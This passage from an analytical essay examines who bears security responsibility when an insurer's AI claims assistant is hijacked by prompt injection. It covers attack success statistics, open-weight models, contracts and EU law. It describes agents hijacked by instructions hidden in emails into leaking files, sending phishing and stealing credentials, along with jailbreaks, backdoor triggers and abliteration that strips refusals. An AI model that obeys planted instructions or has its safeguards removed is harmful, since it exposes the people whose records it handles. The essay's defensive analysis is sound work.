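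The software firm has to build this rule into the assistant, and the insurer has to supply a reliable way to identify its customers. The model developer can do neither. Even if developers cannot remove prompt injection from models, the companies that build on and deploy those models can make particular attacks useless.

### Success rates in 2026

Model developers now measure how often planted instructions succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results by setting and number of attempts, and VentureBeat summarized them. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes newer figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5. These figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and also cover other companies' models.

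| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | – | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
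| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 attempts |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it operated a screen, attacks usually succeeded at least once within 200 attempts. A software firm can therefore learn little from a single success rate for a model unless the test resembles its product. The added safeguards helped, but when the model operated a screen, more than half of the attacks still succeeded by the 200th attempt.

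The benchmark results show that model developers can reduce the problem considerably. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 less than half as often as against Opus 4.8, and a tenth as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol. The software firm behind the insurer's assistant cannot retrain a model, but it can choose one, and these figures suggest that the choice matters a great deal. Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result, although an outside firm designed the test. Newer models are not necessarily more resistant, since the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor.

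Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a web browser, where no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. The Decoder suggested that the problem may be solved for browsers. But if each scenario is an independent trial, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks in 129 scenarios about 5% of the time. Testers are also limited to the attacks they think of. The result is impressive, but it does not refute David C's prediction.

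Customers may not get the same protection when they use a model through another company's product. The security vendor NeuralTrust notes that Opus 5's safety results are consistently better in Anthropic's own application than through the bare API, and that Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards. That comparison covers safety in general and may not hold for prompt injection. Still, the software firm should test its finished assistant rather than rely on figures for the model alone.

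### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try repeatedly, so a low success rate per attempt gives less protection than it seems to. PYMNTS reports a test in which 1% of attacks on Anthropic's defences succeeded, and calls that rate a "meaningful risk". At that rate, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in 299. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 9.5%, but the attacker can use a program to send a thousand emails at almost no cost.

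Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a 2025 benchmark by Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have risen to about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The difference was smaller for Opus 5, which was measured over fewer attempts. Its single-attempt success rate of 0.2% would imply about 3.0% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

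A likely reason is that an average rate combines easy targets with hard ones. Suppose that attacks never succeed against half of all systems and succeed 2% of the time against the other half. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each system, the attacker has succeeded against about 43% of them. For an organization with one of the weaker systems, the chance of a successful attack is about 87%. Treating the attempts as independent, each with a 1% chance of success, would give about 63%. That overstates the average danger and understates the danger to that organization, which may not know which kind of system it has.

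Attackers also learn from failure, so their later attempts may be better. David C expects most attackers to need this practice, and he recommends logging failed requests to tools, which may reveal an attack early. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the insurer blocks the attacker after ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6%. The chance would be nearly the same if a model ten times as robust faced all 100 attempts. But an attacker who practises on a trial account from the same software firm leaves nothing in the insurer's logs, so only the software firm or the API provider could notice the attempts.

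### Repair and containment

These results support the argument that the provider should be responsible when the fault is in a hosted product or a model. Only the company that runs a hosted service can correct its code or filters, and only the developer of a closed model can make it more robust. If the software firm hosts the insurer's assistant, the insurer cannot rewrite the look-up tool, but it can report the problem, restrict the assistant's access or stop using the assistant.

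The argument that the deployer is responsible is correct about access inside the organization. Microsoft could not have reduced the number of files each customer's employees could open, and no model update will narrow a database account that the insurer has set up to read all 400,000 policy files. The organization also decides whether to keep running a system with an unrepaired flaw, provided that someone tells it about the flaw.

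Both the provider and the deploying organization need to work on prompt injection and on flaws in shared components such as the MCP kits. A component's maker can give it a safer default, the companies that build on it have to adopt the new version and check their own inputs, and the deploying organization can isolate whatever remains exposed. The model developer can lower the success rate of prompt injection, but so far not to zero in every setting. The software firm and the insurer can limit how many attempts an attacker gets and which records a successful one exposes.

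The insurer's case shows why neither side's work is enough on its own. If its software firm switched to a model with Opus 5's 0.2% attack success rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would still have about an 18% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. As long as the look-up tool can open any file, one success is enough to expose any policyholder the attacker chooses. If the tool can open only the verified sender's own file, the attacker can't get anyone else's file at either success rate. But the insurer can impose that limit only if the software firm has built the tool to support it.

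## Third-party components and open-weight models

Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once because the product ran only on Microsoft's servers. A developer that publishes its model's *weights* (the trained parameters) cannot change the copies people have downloaded. It also cannot see what people ask those copies, and often does not know who has them.

The 2023 guidelines make providers responsible for downstream security because customers cannot see or judge what they are using. After an open release, the developer still knows more than anyone else about how it trained the model, but it can no longer act on that knowledge in other companies' systems. It is therefore less responsible for what happens after release, but remains at least as responsible for the state of the model on release day, because it cannot correct the copies later.

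### Three ways to run a model

The insurer's assistant could run on a closed model behind an API, on an open-weight model that another company hosts, or on an open-weight model on the insurer's own servers.

| | Closed model behind an API | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the insurer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the requests | The API provider | The host | The insurer |
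| How a corrected model reaches the assistant | The API provider replaces the old one | The developer publishes it, and the host decides whether to load it | The developer publishes it, and the insurer has to notice, test and install it |
| Who can withdraw a dangerous version | The API provider, for everyone | Each host, for its own customers | The insurer, for itself |
| Who can filter requests at the model server | The API provider | The host | The insurer |
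| Where the text of claims emails goes | To the API provider | To the host | Nowhere outside |

If a hosting company runs the model, the insurer still has a supplier that can keep logs, run filters and switch versions. But that supplier did not train the model and may know little about how it responds to planted instructions. In its framework, CoSAI gives companies that serve models a separate role and expects them to prevent malicious or compromised model files from running.

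Two hosts can also offer different versions of a model under one name. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, ran into this problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI tested a compressed version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. It warned that tests through Z.ai's API or other hosts might give different results, especially on security. A software firm that buys access to a model from a host should ask which version it will get and which filters the host applies.

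### The insurer downloads the model

Suppose the insurer does not want medical reports to leave its building. It downloads an open-weight model and runs it, together with the software firm's assistant, on its own machines. The software firm still has to restrict the look-up tool and filter the mail, as it did when it hosted the assistant, but the duties related to the model change more.

| Duty | Who has it now |
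|---|---|
| Log requests to the model and protect the logs | The insurer, in place of the API provider |
| Check the model file before loading it | The insurer, in place of the API provider |
| Look out for warnings about the model and install new versions | The insurer, in place of the API provider |
| Test the model before release and publish the results | The model developer, as before |
| Document the training data, the intended uses and the known failures | The model developer, as before |
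| Publish signatures for the model files | The model developer, as before |
| Spot an attack that appears at many customers at once | Nobody |
| Replace or withdraw a flawed version everywhere | Nobody |
| Cut off customers who misuse the model | Nobody |

The NCSC and its partners want developers to compute and share a cryptographic hash or signature of a model's files as soon as they finish training it. A *hash* is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A signature also ties the file to whoever signed it. An API customer has no use for either because it never handles the files, but the insurer can use them to confirm that its download is the one the developer published.

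Organizations that run an open-weight model on their own servers lose the protection of a provider's monitoring. An API provider that notices the same odd paragraph in mail to thirty insurers can warn them or filter it. If each insurer runs the model on a private server, nobody sees the pattern across all thirty. An attacker can also download the same model and practise on a private copy without any provider recording the attempts.

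Fixes also spread more slowly. Suppose the developer learns that a certain wording makes its model follow planted instructions, and publishes a better version. If a tenth of the organizations still running the old version replace it each month, 53% of the original group will still be running it after six months and 28% after a year. Attackers can also learn from the developer's announcement that the old version is worth trying.

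In exchange, a break-in at an API provider can no longer expose the insurer's correspondence, and no supplier can replace the model without warning. But none of this would have prevented the original disclosure, because the look-up tool can still open any file. The insurer has taken on several technical jobs, while the flaw that caused the loss remains with the software firm. A large insurer may have the staff for those jobs, but a small one probably does not and may be choosing between two weaknesses it cannot assess.

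The insurer is also unlikely to get the threat model that the NSA and its partners tell deployers to require from the developer. Someone who downloads a free model usually has no agreement with the developer beyond the licence, so the insurer can read what the developer has published but cannot demand more.

### Untrusted files

Opening a model file can run an attacker's code. Saving a trained model to a file so that other people can load it is called *serialization*. In some common formats, such as Python's pickle, the file holds the model's parameters and instructions for rebuilding the model, and the loading program carries out those instructions. An attacker can add an instruction that, for example, copies the machine's passwords, then upload the file to a model-sharing site under a plausible name. If an engineer at the insurer loads the file, the attacker's code runs immediately with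 the engineer's permissions.

In 2023 the NCSC and its partners told providers to scan and isolate third-party models and serialized weights when importing them, and to treat them as "untrusted third-party code". They also told providers to check that any outside software library they use can guard against model files that run code when loaded.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NCSC-NZ's copy of the Australian-led guidance on AI supply chains, cites research from 2025 that found malicious model files on popular sharing platforms, where security checks had failed to flag them. The agencies do not name the platforms or say how many files were found. This shows that a platform's own scan can miss malicious files, but not how likely an ordinary download is to be malicious.

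Attackers can also get in through software libraries. The same guidance describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on their machines. The advice to use reputable sources would have helped them little, since they had reason to trust the package. Mining is a fairly mild use of such access, which could have exposed the insurer's policy files if its server had been compromised in the same way.

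The 2023 advice on automatic updates fits this case poorly, because a machine that installs each new release within the hour is among the first to receive a compromised one. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend keeping a registry of model versions that the organization has verified, tested and approved. An organization that did the same for libraries would install genuine fixes somewhat later, but others would have more time to discover a compromised release before the organization installed it.

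Agents make the problem worse because they can add components while they run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers publish malicious tools and agents under names that copy or resemble legitimate ones. Some tools and agents also load new packages dynamically, so a component may enter the insurer's system months after anyone last reviewed the system.

### Whether distrust fits the general rule

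It seems odd to make providers responsible for their customers' security while telling those customers to distrust what providers supply. If the model developer is responsible for the outcome, the software firm should be able to rely on the developer's files.

Distinguishing the file from its developer resolves much of the conflict. The developer may have published a clean file that someone else altered and uploaded again. The developer cannot take responsibility for a copy it didn't make, and the person who altered the file will not. The software firm that imported the file is also a provider, so under the general rule it has a duty to the insurer to scan the file.

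The remaining conflict is about expertise, as it was with due diligence, because an importer that cannot evaluate a component still has to check it. The importer can do part of this check without understanding the model, by first opening the file on a machine that has no stored passwords and no network connection. This protects against code hidden in the file, but it does not show how readily the model follows instructions in a stranger's email. It is also unlikely to expose *backdoor poisoning*, in which somebody modifies a model so that it misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger and otherwise performs normally.

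For those dangers, the importer still depends on whoever trained the model, as under the general rule. That rule works if the trainer is an established company that publishes its tests. If the trainer is an anonymous account on a sharing site, nobody can be held responsible, and the importer's realistic choice is not to use the model.

### What buyers and suppliers should exchange

Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, lists what changed in the March 2026 edition of the supply chain guidance, including new advice to quarantine outside data before using it and to test whether models perform as expected. NCSC-NZ and its partners also make recommendations about buying AI components:

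- Suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them, and contracts should say how security responsibilities divide.
- Contracts can also give the buyer audit rights, set continuity requirements and restrict the use of its data for training.
- Buyers should prefer file formats that hold only weights and cannot execute code. The agencies say these rarely have significant downsides.
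- Buyers should verify hashes and signatures. The agencies caution that such a check cannot detect changes made before the source published the file.
- Buyers should require a bill of materials for the AI components as well as for the ordinary software, and keep both up to date.

The first two items require a contract with a supplier, which the insurer has in the hosted arrangements. It has no such contract for a downloaded model, so it can only choose the format, check the signature and read the documentation.

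When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company with a software bill of materials can look up whether it uses that library. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries outlined a version for AI in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the German agency BSI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) then worked out which entries it should contain in addition to those that any software needs. An update to the general list, published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), also acknowledges that AI systems may need more entries.

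The group sorts its entries into seven clusters: the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance indicators. For the insurer's downloaded model, the useful entries would be these:

- the producer of the model, which can be several companies
- its lineage, meaning the earlier models from which someone derived it
- its known weaknesses and limitations
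- the hash of its files and the method used to compute it
- the controls against prompt injection, and any measurements of robustness
- a link to a database of known vulnerabilities

The list is less useful for closed models. The group says that whoever writes the list should enter the hash as unknown if they have no access to the model file, and a software firm that uses a model through an API never has access. The firm would have to rely on the API provider to supply a list of its own. The group addresses both developers and deployers but does not say which should write the list, and it allows someone other than a component's producer to write it.

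The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the elements on its list are not mandatory, and that a list improves security only if companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and to security advisories. This approach works better for libraries than for models. A scanner can match a library's version number against a catalogue of known flaws. But most models have some tendency to obey planted instructions, and the group sets no level at which that tendency would count as a defect. The group also considered an entry for how autonomously a system acts, but left it out partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently. A reader of the list would therefore learn which model the assistant contains, but might not learn that it answers mail without supervision.

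### How well open-weight models resist attack

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

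The first result matters much more for the insurer, which was attacked through instructions hidden in an email. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. Jailbreaking is a danger to outsiders, because the person using the model wants the harmful answer.

One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so these figures don't simply compare open models with closed ones. How DeepSeek trained its models probably explains at least as much of the gap as their open weights do. CAISI has an official interest in the outcome, since the US government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the report as proof that "American AI dominates". Even so, a twelvefold difference is too large for presentation to explain.

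CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 makes the point about training more clearly. The testers ran each model as an agent in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of hiding place and malicious task, they used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured how well that attack worked on another set. GLM-5.2 was never hijacked in this test. For one task, they also ran an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

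CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, which seems right because the harder half of the test used only one task. The comparison with closed models doesn't isolate the quality of the model, because CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers. The DeepSeek tests also used locally run weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The comparison does fairly show what each kind of customer receives. An insurer that downloads GLM-5.2 would have to add its own filters to get anything comparable to a closed service.

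The two evaluations suggest that the choice of model matters more to the insurer than whether its weights are open. Because the weights were open, CAISI could test both companies' models without anyone's permission. Z.ai had published no security results of its own.

### Responsibility after fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* a model means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job better. The software firm might fine-tune a downloaded model on 5,000 past claims letters and the replies that handlers sent. This changes the model's parameters, and the original developer's test results describe the model before that change.

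The guidance differs on when a company that uses a model becomes a developer of it. The UK's Code counts anyone who adapts a model as a Developer. CoSAI sets a higher bar, and treats companies as model providers if they "significantly modify existing models for distribution". It treats a company that makes only light changes, such as writing a prompt or connecting the model to documents, as an application developer. An insurer that retrains a model heavily for its own claims department fits neither description, because its change is not light and it distributes nothing. It is sensible to treat the insurer as a developer anyway, since nobody else knows what it did to the model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group avoids choosing a threshold by letting the bill of materials list every company that took part in training or fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish which of them is responsible for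 the result.

The size of a change to a model is a poor test of how much it affects security. CAISI mentions *abliteration*, an edit to the parameters that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse requests. Such an edit can remove the protection that the developer spent months building while leaving the rest of the model much as it was.

A better rule is to hold each company responsible for the effects of its own changes. The software firm is responsible for the letters it trained on, for any loss of resistance to planted instructions, and for testing the model again before supplying it. The original developer remains responsible for what it put into the model and what it said about it. If the original model contained a hidden trigger that survived the fine-tuning, the firm did not create that trigger, though it may have been careless in choosing the model.

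This rule requires the firm to test the model before and after the change. Suppose it tries 500 planted instructions on the original model and 15 succeed, then tries the same 500 on its fine-tuned version and 60 succeed. Such a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the firm knows that its training made the model more vulnerable. If it tests only the fine-tuned version, it still knows that it should not sell the product, but it cannot tell whether the weakness came from the base model or from the letters it used for training. NCSC-NZ and its partners consider testing especially important after fine-tuning, because the risk of degraded performance is higher.

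Some API providers fine-tune a closed model on a customer's examples and keep the result on their own servers. The customer has the same duty to choose its examples well and test the model as it would if it fine-tuned an open-weight model. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider can still monitor the modified model, filter its output and withdraw it.

Several companies or hobbyists may have modified an open-weight model in turn. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, NIST found that modified versions of Chinese models on public repositories now outnumber, by some measures, the contributions of the major American providers combined. An organization that downloads the fourth modification in a chain may know the last three modifiers only by username. The lineage entry in a bill of materials would help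 if each modifier filled it in honestly.

### Asking more of open-weight developers

The main reason to ask more of open-weight developers is that they cannot undo a release. An API provider can correct a serious weakness the same week it is discovered, so it can leave some weaknesses to be found in use. An open-weight developer has to find them before release. CAISI also points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist clever prompts. If a developer relies on refusals to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, users can remove that protection.

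In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 while their findings could still affect the release of its weights. Moonshot had launched the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial network access, and nobody will be able to cut off a user who does this once the weights are public.

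The same test also supports an argument against placing burdens only on open releases, since those burdens would not cover the strongest models. The leading American models, which are closed, averaged 28.5 steps, so attackers who can get access to them have better tools than Kimi K3. A closed model's provider can watch for such use and stop it, but this protection depends on how good the provider's monitoring is.

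There is also the question of who would bear the extra duties. A university group that publishes a small model earns nothing from the insurer and has no say in how the insurer uses it. If publishing weights meant answering for every later use, many such groups would stop, and the insurer would have fewer models to choose from and a greater dependence on the few companies that sell access. It would also lose benefits that a closed service doesn't offer, such as keeping its correspondence in the building and letting outsiders test the exact model it runs. And because the guidance is voluntary, careful developers would take on the cost while careless ones ignored it. (Legal rules for open-source releases are a separate matter.)

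These objections are strong against holding a developer responsible for events after release, which it can't observe or control, but much weaker against expecting thorough work beforehand. A developer can sign its files, publish them in a format that cannot run code, name a contact for security reports and state how often the model obeyed planted instructions in tests. It could reasonably do more testing on more capable models, and give outside testers access to the most capable ones early enough to act on their findings before publishing the weights. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which leaves little time to retrain anything.

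## Whether contracts and law make the division hold

The joint guidance is voluntary, so only contracts or legislation can make a division of responsibility binding. Large model providers' standard contracts leave most of the cost of a security failure with the customer, nearly the reverse of the 2023 rule. EU law moves part of that cost back to suppliers, but some of its main duties don't start until 2027 or 2028, and many of them would not apply to the insurer's claims assistant.

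### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

A software firm that builds on a hosted model usually accepts the API provider's standard terms online. A large bank may negotiate better terms, but a small firm rarely can.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service and its outputs "as is", meaning that Anthropic does not guarantee their quality beyond the written terms. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. This warranty covers only what the documentation says. If OpenAI has published no figure for how often a model obeys planted instructions, the warranty does not hold the model to any particular rate.

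Both companies also use *indemnities*, in which one party promises to defend the other against an outsider's claim and to pay any resulting award.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Most that it pays the customer | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same |
| Exceptions to that limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, unless OpenAI breaches its security measures or confidentiality, or is grossly negligent |
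| Outsiders' claims that it takes over from the customer | Infringement of intellectual property | The same |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer takes over from it | Those related to the customer's inputs or data, or to prohibited uses | Those related to the customer's application or content, or to use in breach of the agreement |

ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), from an independent service that tracks companies' terms, records the same exceptions in OpenAI's version of 1 January 2026. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, found in figures published with Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. A third offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Only 17% warranted that the product would match its documentation, so by that measure OpenAI's warranty is unusually generous.

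OpenAI's one specific promise about security concerns its own operations. Its measures include multi-factor login for staff and a review process for access to customers' data. OpenAI also gives customers an auditor's report once a year if they ask. These measures protect the insurer's correspondence against a break-in at OpenAI. But if a planted paragraph makes the model request the wrong file, OpenAI has not broken any of these promises.

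The customer has more duties, and both companies make it responsible for everything that happens under its account. Anthropic's customers must decide whether a person should review outputs before anyone uses them, and must promptly report a compromised account. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users of the agents in its own products responsible for what those agents do and share, and require users to set suitable limits and review the agents' actions. These duties resemble the agencies' 2026 advice to operators, but users have agreed to them.

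Providers promise even less for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for such services to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is lower. Google Cloud caps its liability for pre-release products at $25,000 and tells customers not to process personal data with them. An insurer that tested one of Google's preview models on real claims files would be going against that written advice.

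Reselling complicates the chain further. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms but disclaims responsibility for those platforms. If the servers fail, a software firm that bought access through one of them has to turn to the cloud company.

### What a limit on liability does

Suppose the software firm pays $50,000 a year for API access, and a fault on the API provider's servers exposes the files of 20,000 policyholders. If letters, a call centre and credit monitoring cost $40 per person, the total is $800,000. The API provider would owe at most $50,000, and the firm and the insurer would have to pay the rest.

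A limit tied to fees weakens the incentive that Calabresi's test relies on, especially when a fault affects few customers. Suppose that repairing the fault costs $5 million and that attackers will certainly exploit it if it is left unrepaired. If it affects 1,000 customers like this firm, the API provider faces up to $50 million in claims and has good reason to repair it. If it affects only ten, the repair is still worth making because their losses total $8 million, but the provider is liable for only $500,000. The provider would therefore save money by not repairing the fault, unless it expected to lose customers.

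Such limits have a reasonable defence. An API provider charges by the amount of text it processes, whether the text concerns parking permits or medical reports. If it had to cover every customer's losses in full, it would have to investigate each customer's business or charge all of them more. The insurer knows what its files are worth and can buy insurance against losing them. This argument, which also supports deployer ownership, is much weaker when the fault is on the API provider's own servers.

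The indemnities depart further from the 2023 rule than the limits do, because they make the next company down the chain answer for its supplier. Suppose the policyholder whose file leaked sues Anthropic directly. Anthropic's customers must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to their inputs, and her file reached the model as part of an input. On that reading, the software firm would have to defend Anthropic, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law. The 12-month limit would not apply. OpenAI's customers take on a similar duty for claims related to the applications they build.

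Providers closely follow the part of the 2023 guidelines that calls for telling customers which security tasks they are responsible for. The agencies meant this statement to accompany the provider's ownership of security outcomes, but in the contracts it largely replaces that ownership. Providers may still take care beyond what their contracts require. Anthropic, for example, publishes how often planted instructions succeed against its models, but its commercial terms do not require this, so customers cannot use them to make it continue.

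OpenAI asks more of the companies it buys from. Its *Supplier Security Measures* require a supplier whose breach causes a security incident to reimburse OpenAI for legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring, up to the limit in their contract. The insurer could ask the software firm for the same clause. If the firm agreed, it would owe the insurer these costs but could recover only a small part of them from its API provider.

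EU law gives the insurer some help in those negotiations. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and most insurers since January 2025, requires their contracts for computer services to include certain terms, such as a duty on the supplier to help with an incident at no extra charge or at a price fixed in advance. A software firm that refuses these terms loses much of its market. The Act still leaves the insurer fully responsible to its regulator for whatever it outsources.

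### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a provider in nearly the same words as the 2023 guidelines, but its definition also covers general-purpose models. A deployer is an organization that uses a system under its own authority. The Act divides duties by role, as the UK's voluntary Code does, but enforces them with fines.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He says whoever designs a model should owe information and safety work upstream, while those who adapt or use it should manage the risks of the particular use. This gives a reason for each party's share in the division by role. It works well for the look-up tool, which the software firm controls, and for the database account, which the insurer controls. It helps less with prompt injection, because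 every company in the chain can foresee it and none controls it fully.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which it lists by use. In insurance, the list covers systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health policies. An assistant that answers claims by email is probably not on the list. The software firm would then have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act would set no security standard for the product.

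Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The companies may agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

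Suppose the insurer finds that the assistant summarizes medical reports well and starts using the summaries to set life insurance premiums. The insurer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the code. The software firm must cooperate and hand over technical information, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A careful supplier will put this prohibition in its terms. ConductAtlas reports that by October 2026 Google Cloud had extended its ban on high-risk activities to cover AI agents, although a company's definition of "high-risk" need not match the Act's.

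### When a modified model becomes a new one

Different rules determine when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Teichmann cites other scholars who regard the question of when this happens as one of the Act's greatest uncertainties. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 proposed that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties would then cover only the modification.

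Ordinary fine-tuning is far below that threshold. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the software firm fine-tunes it on 5,000 letter-and-reply pairs. If each pair has 1,000 tokens and the firm goes through them three times, it trains on 15 million tokens. Since the number of parameters is unchanged, the firm uses a millionth of the original computing power. It would need to use over 300,000 times as much to become a provider of the model.

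Companies need a number that is easy to check, and this one is, but it measures the effort put into a change rather than how the change affects the model. A firm could make a model much less secure with an edit as small as abliteration without becoming the model's provider. The firm would still be responsible for the product it sells, as the provider of the AI system, but the Act requires little of it if the system is not high-risk.

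### What model providers must disclose, and which security duties apply

The provider of a general-purpose model must give firms that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. An annex to the Act lists the minimum, including the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the maximum size of an input and a description of the training data. Teichmann expects this to give those firms what they need for their own risk management. That seems optimistic for security, because the list does not include the results of adversarial tests. A provider could fill in every item without revealing how often its model follows planted instructions. A software firm could argue that this is a limitation it has to understand, but it would be relying on the general wording of the duty rather than the list.

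Open-weight developers are exempt from this duty if they release a model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. Teichmann attributes this lighter treatment to developers' loss of control over copies of the model, but developers can document a model's flaws without that control. The exemption does not apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this class.

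For that class, the Act also requires adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents, and adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. The cybersecurity requirement is mainly about theft and tampering. Article 15, which covers providers of high-risk systems, is closer to the insurer's problem. It requires a system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use or output by exploiting its weaknesses, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act does not name prompt injection, but the wording seems broad enough to include it.

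Teichmann summarizes the duties that deployers of high-risk systems have themselves. They must follow the provider's instructions, train staff, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system presents a risk, they must stop using it. The duty to follow the provider's instructions gives those instructions legal force that an ordinary product manual lacks, and it could encourage providers to write instructions so cautious that few customers can comply.

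The EU has postponed many of these duties. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards were late, and the National Law Review reported that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The table also includes two other laws that affect AI products.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for providers of new general-purpose models; older models have until August 2027 |
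| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive, for products put on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as pricing life insurance |
| 11 December 2027 | The other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
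| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices |

The Commission's new powers let it demand documents, test models and fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) comes closer than the AI Act to requiring products to be secure by design. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a network, whether or not they contain AI. From December 2027, manufacturers must make sure their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, use secure default settings, control access to data and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also draw up a software bill of materials and examine the third-party components they use.

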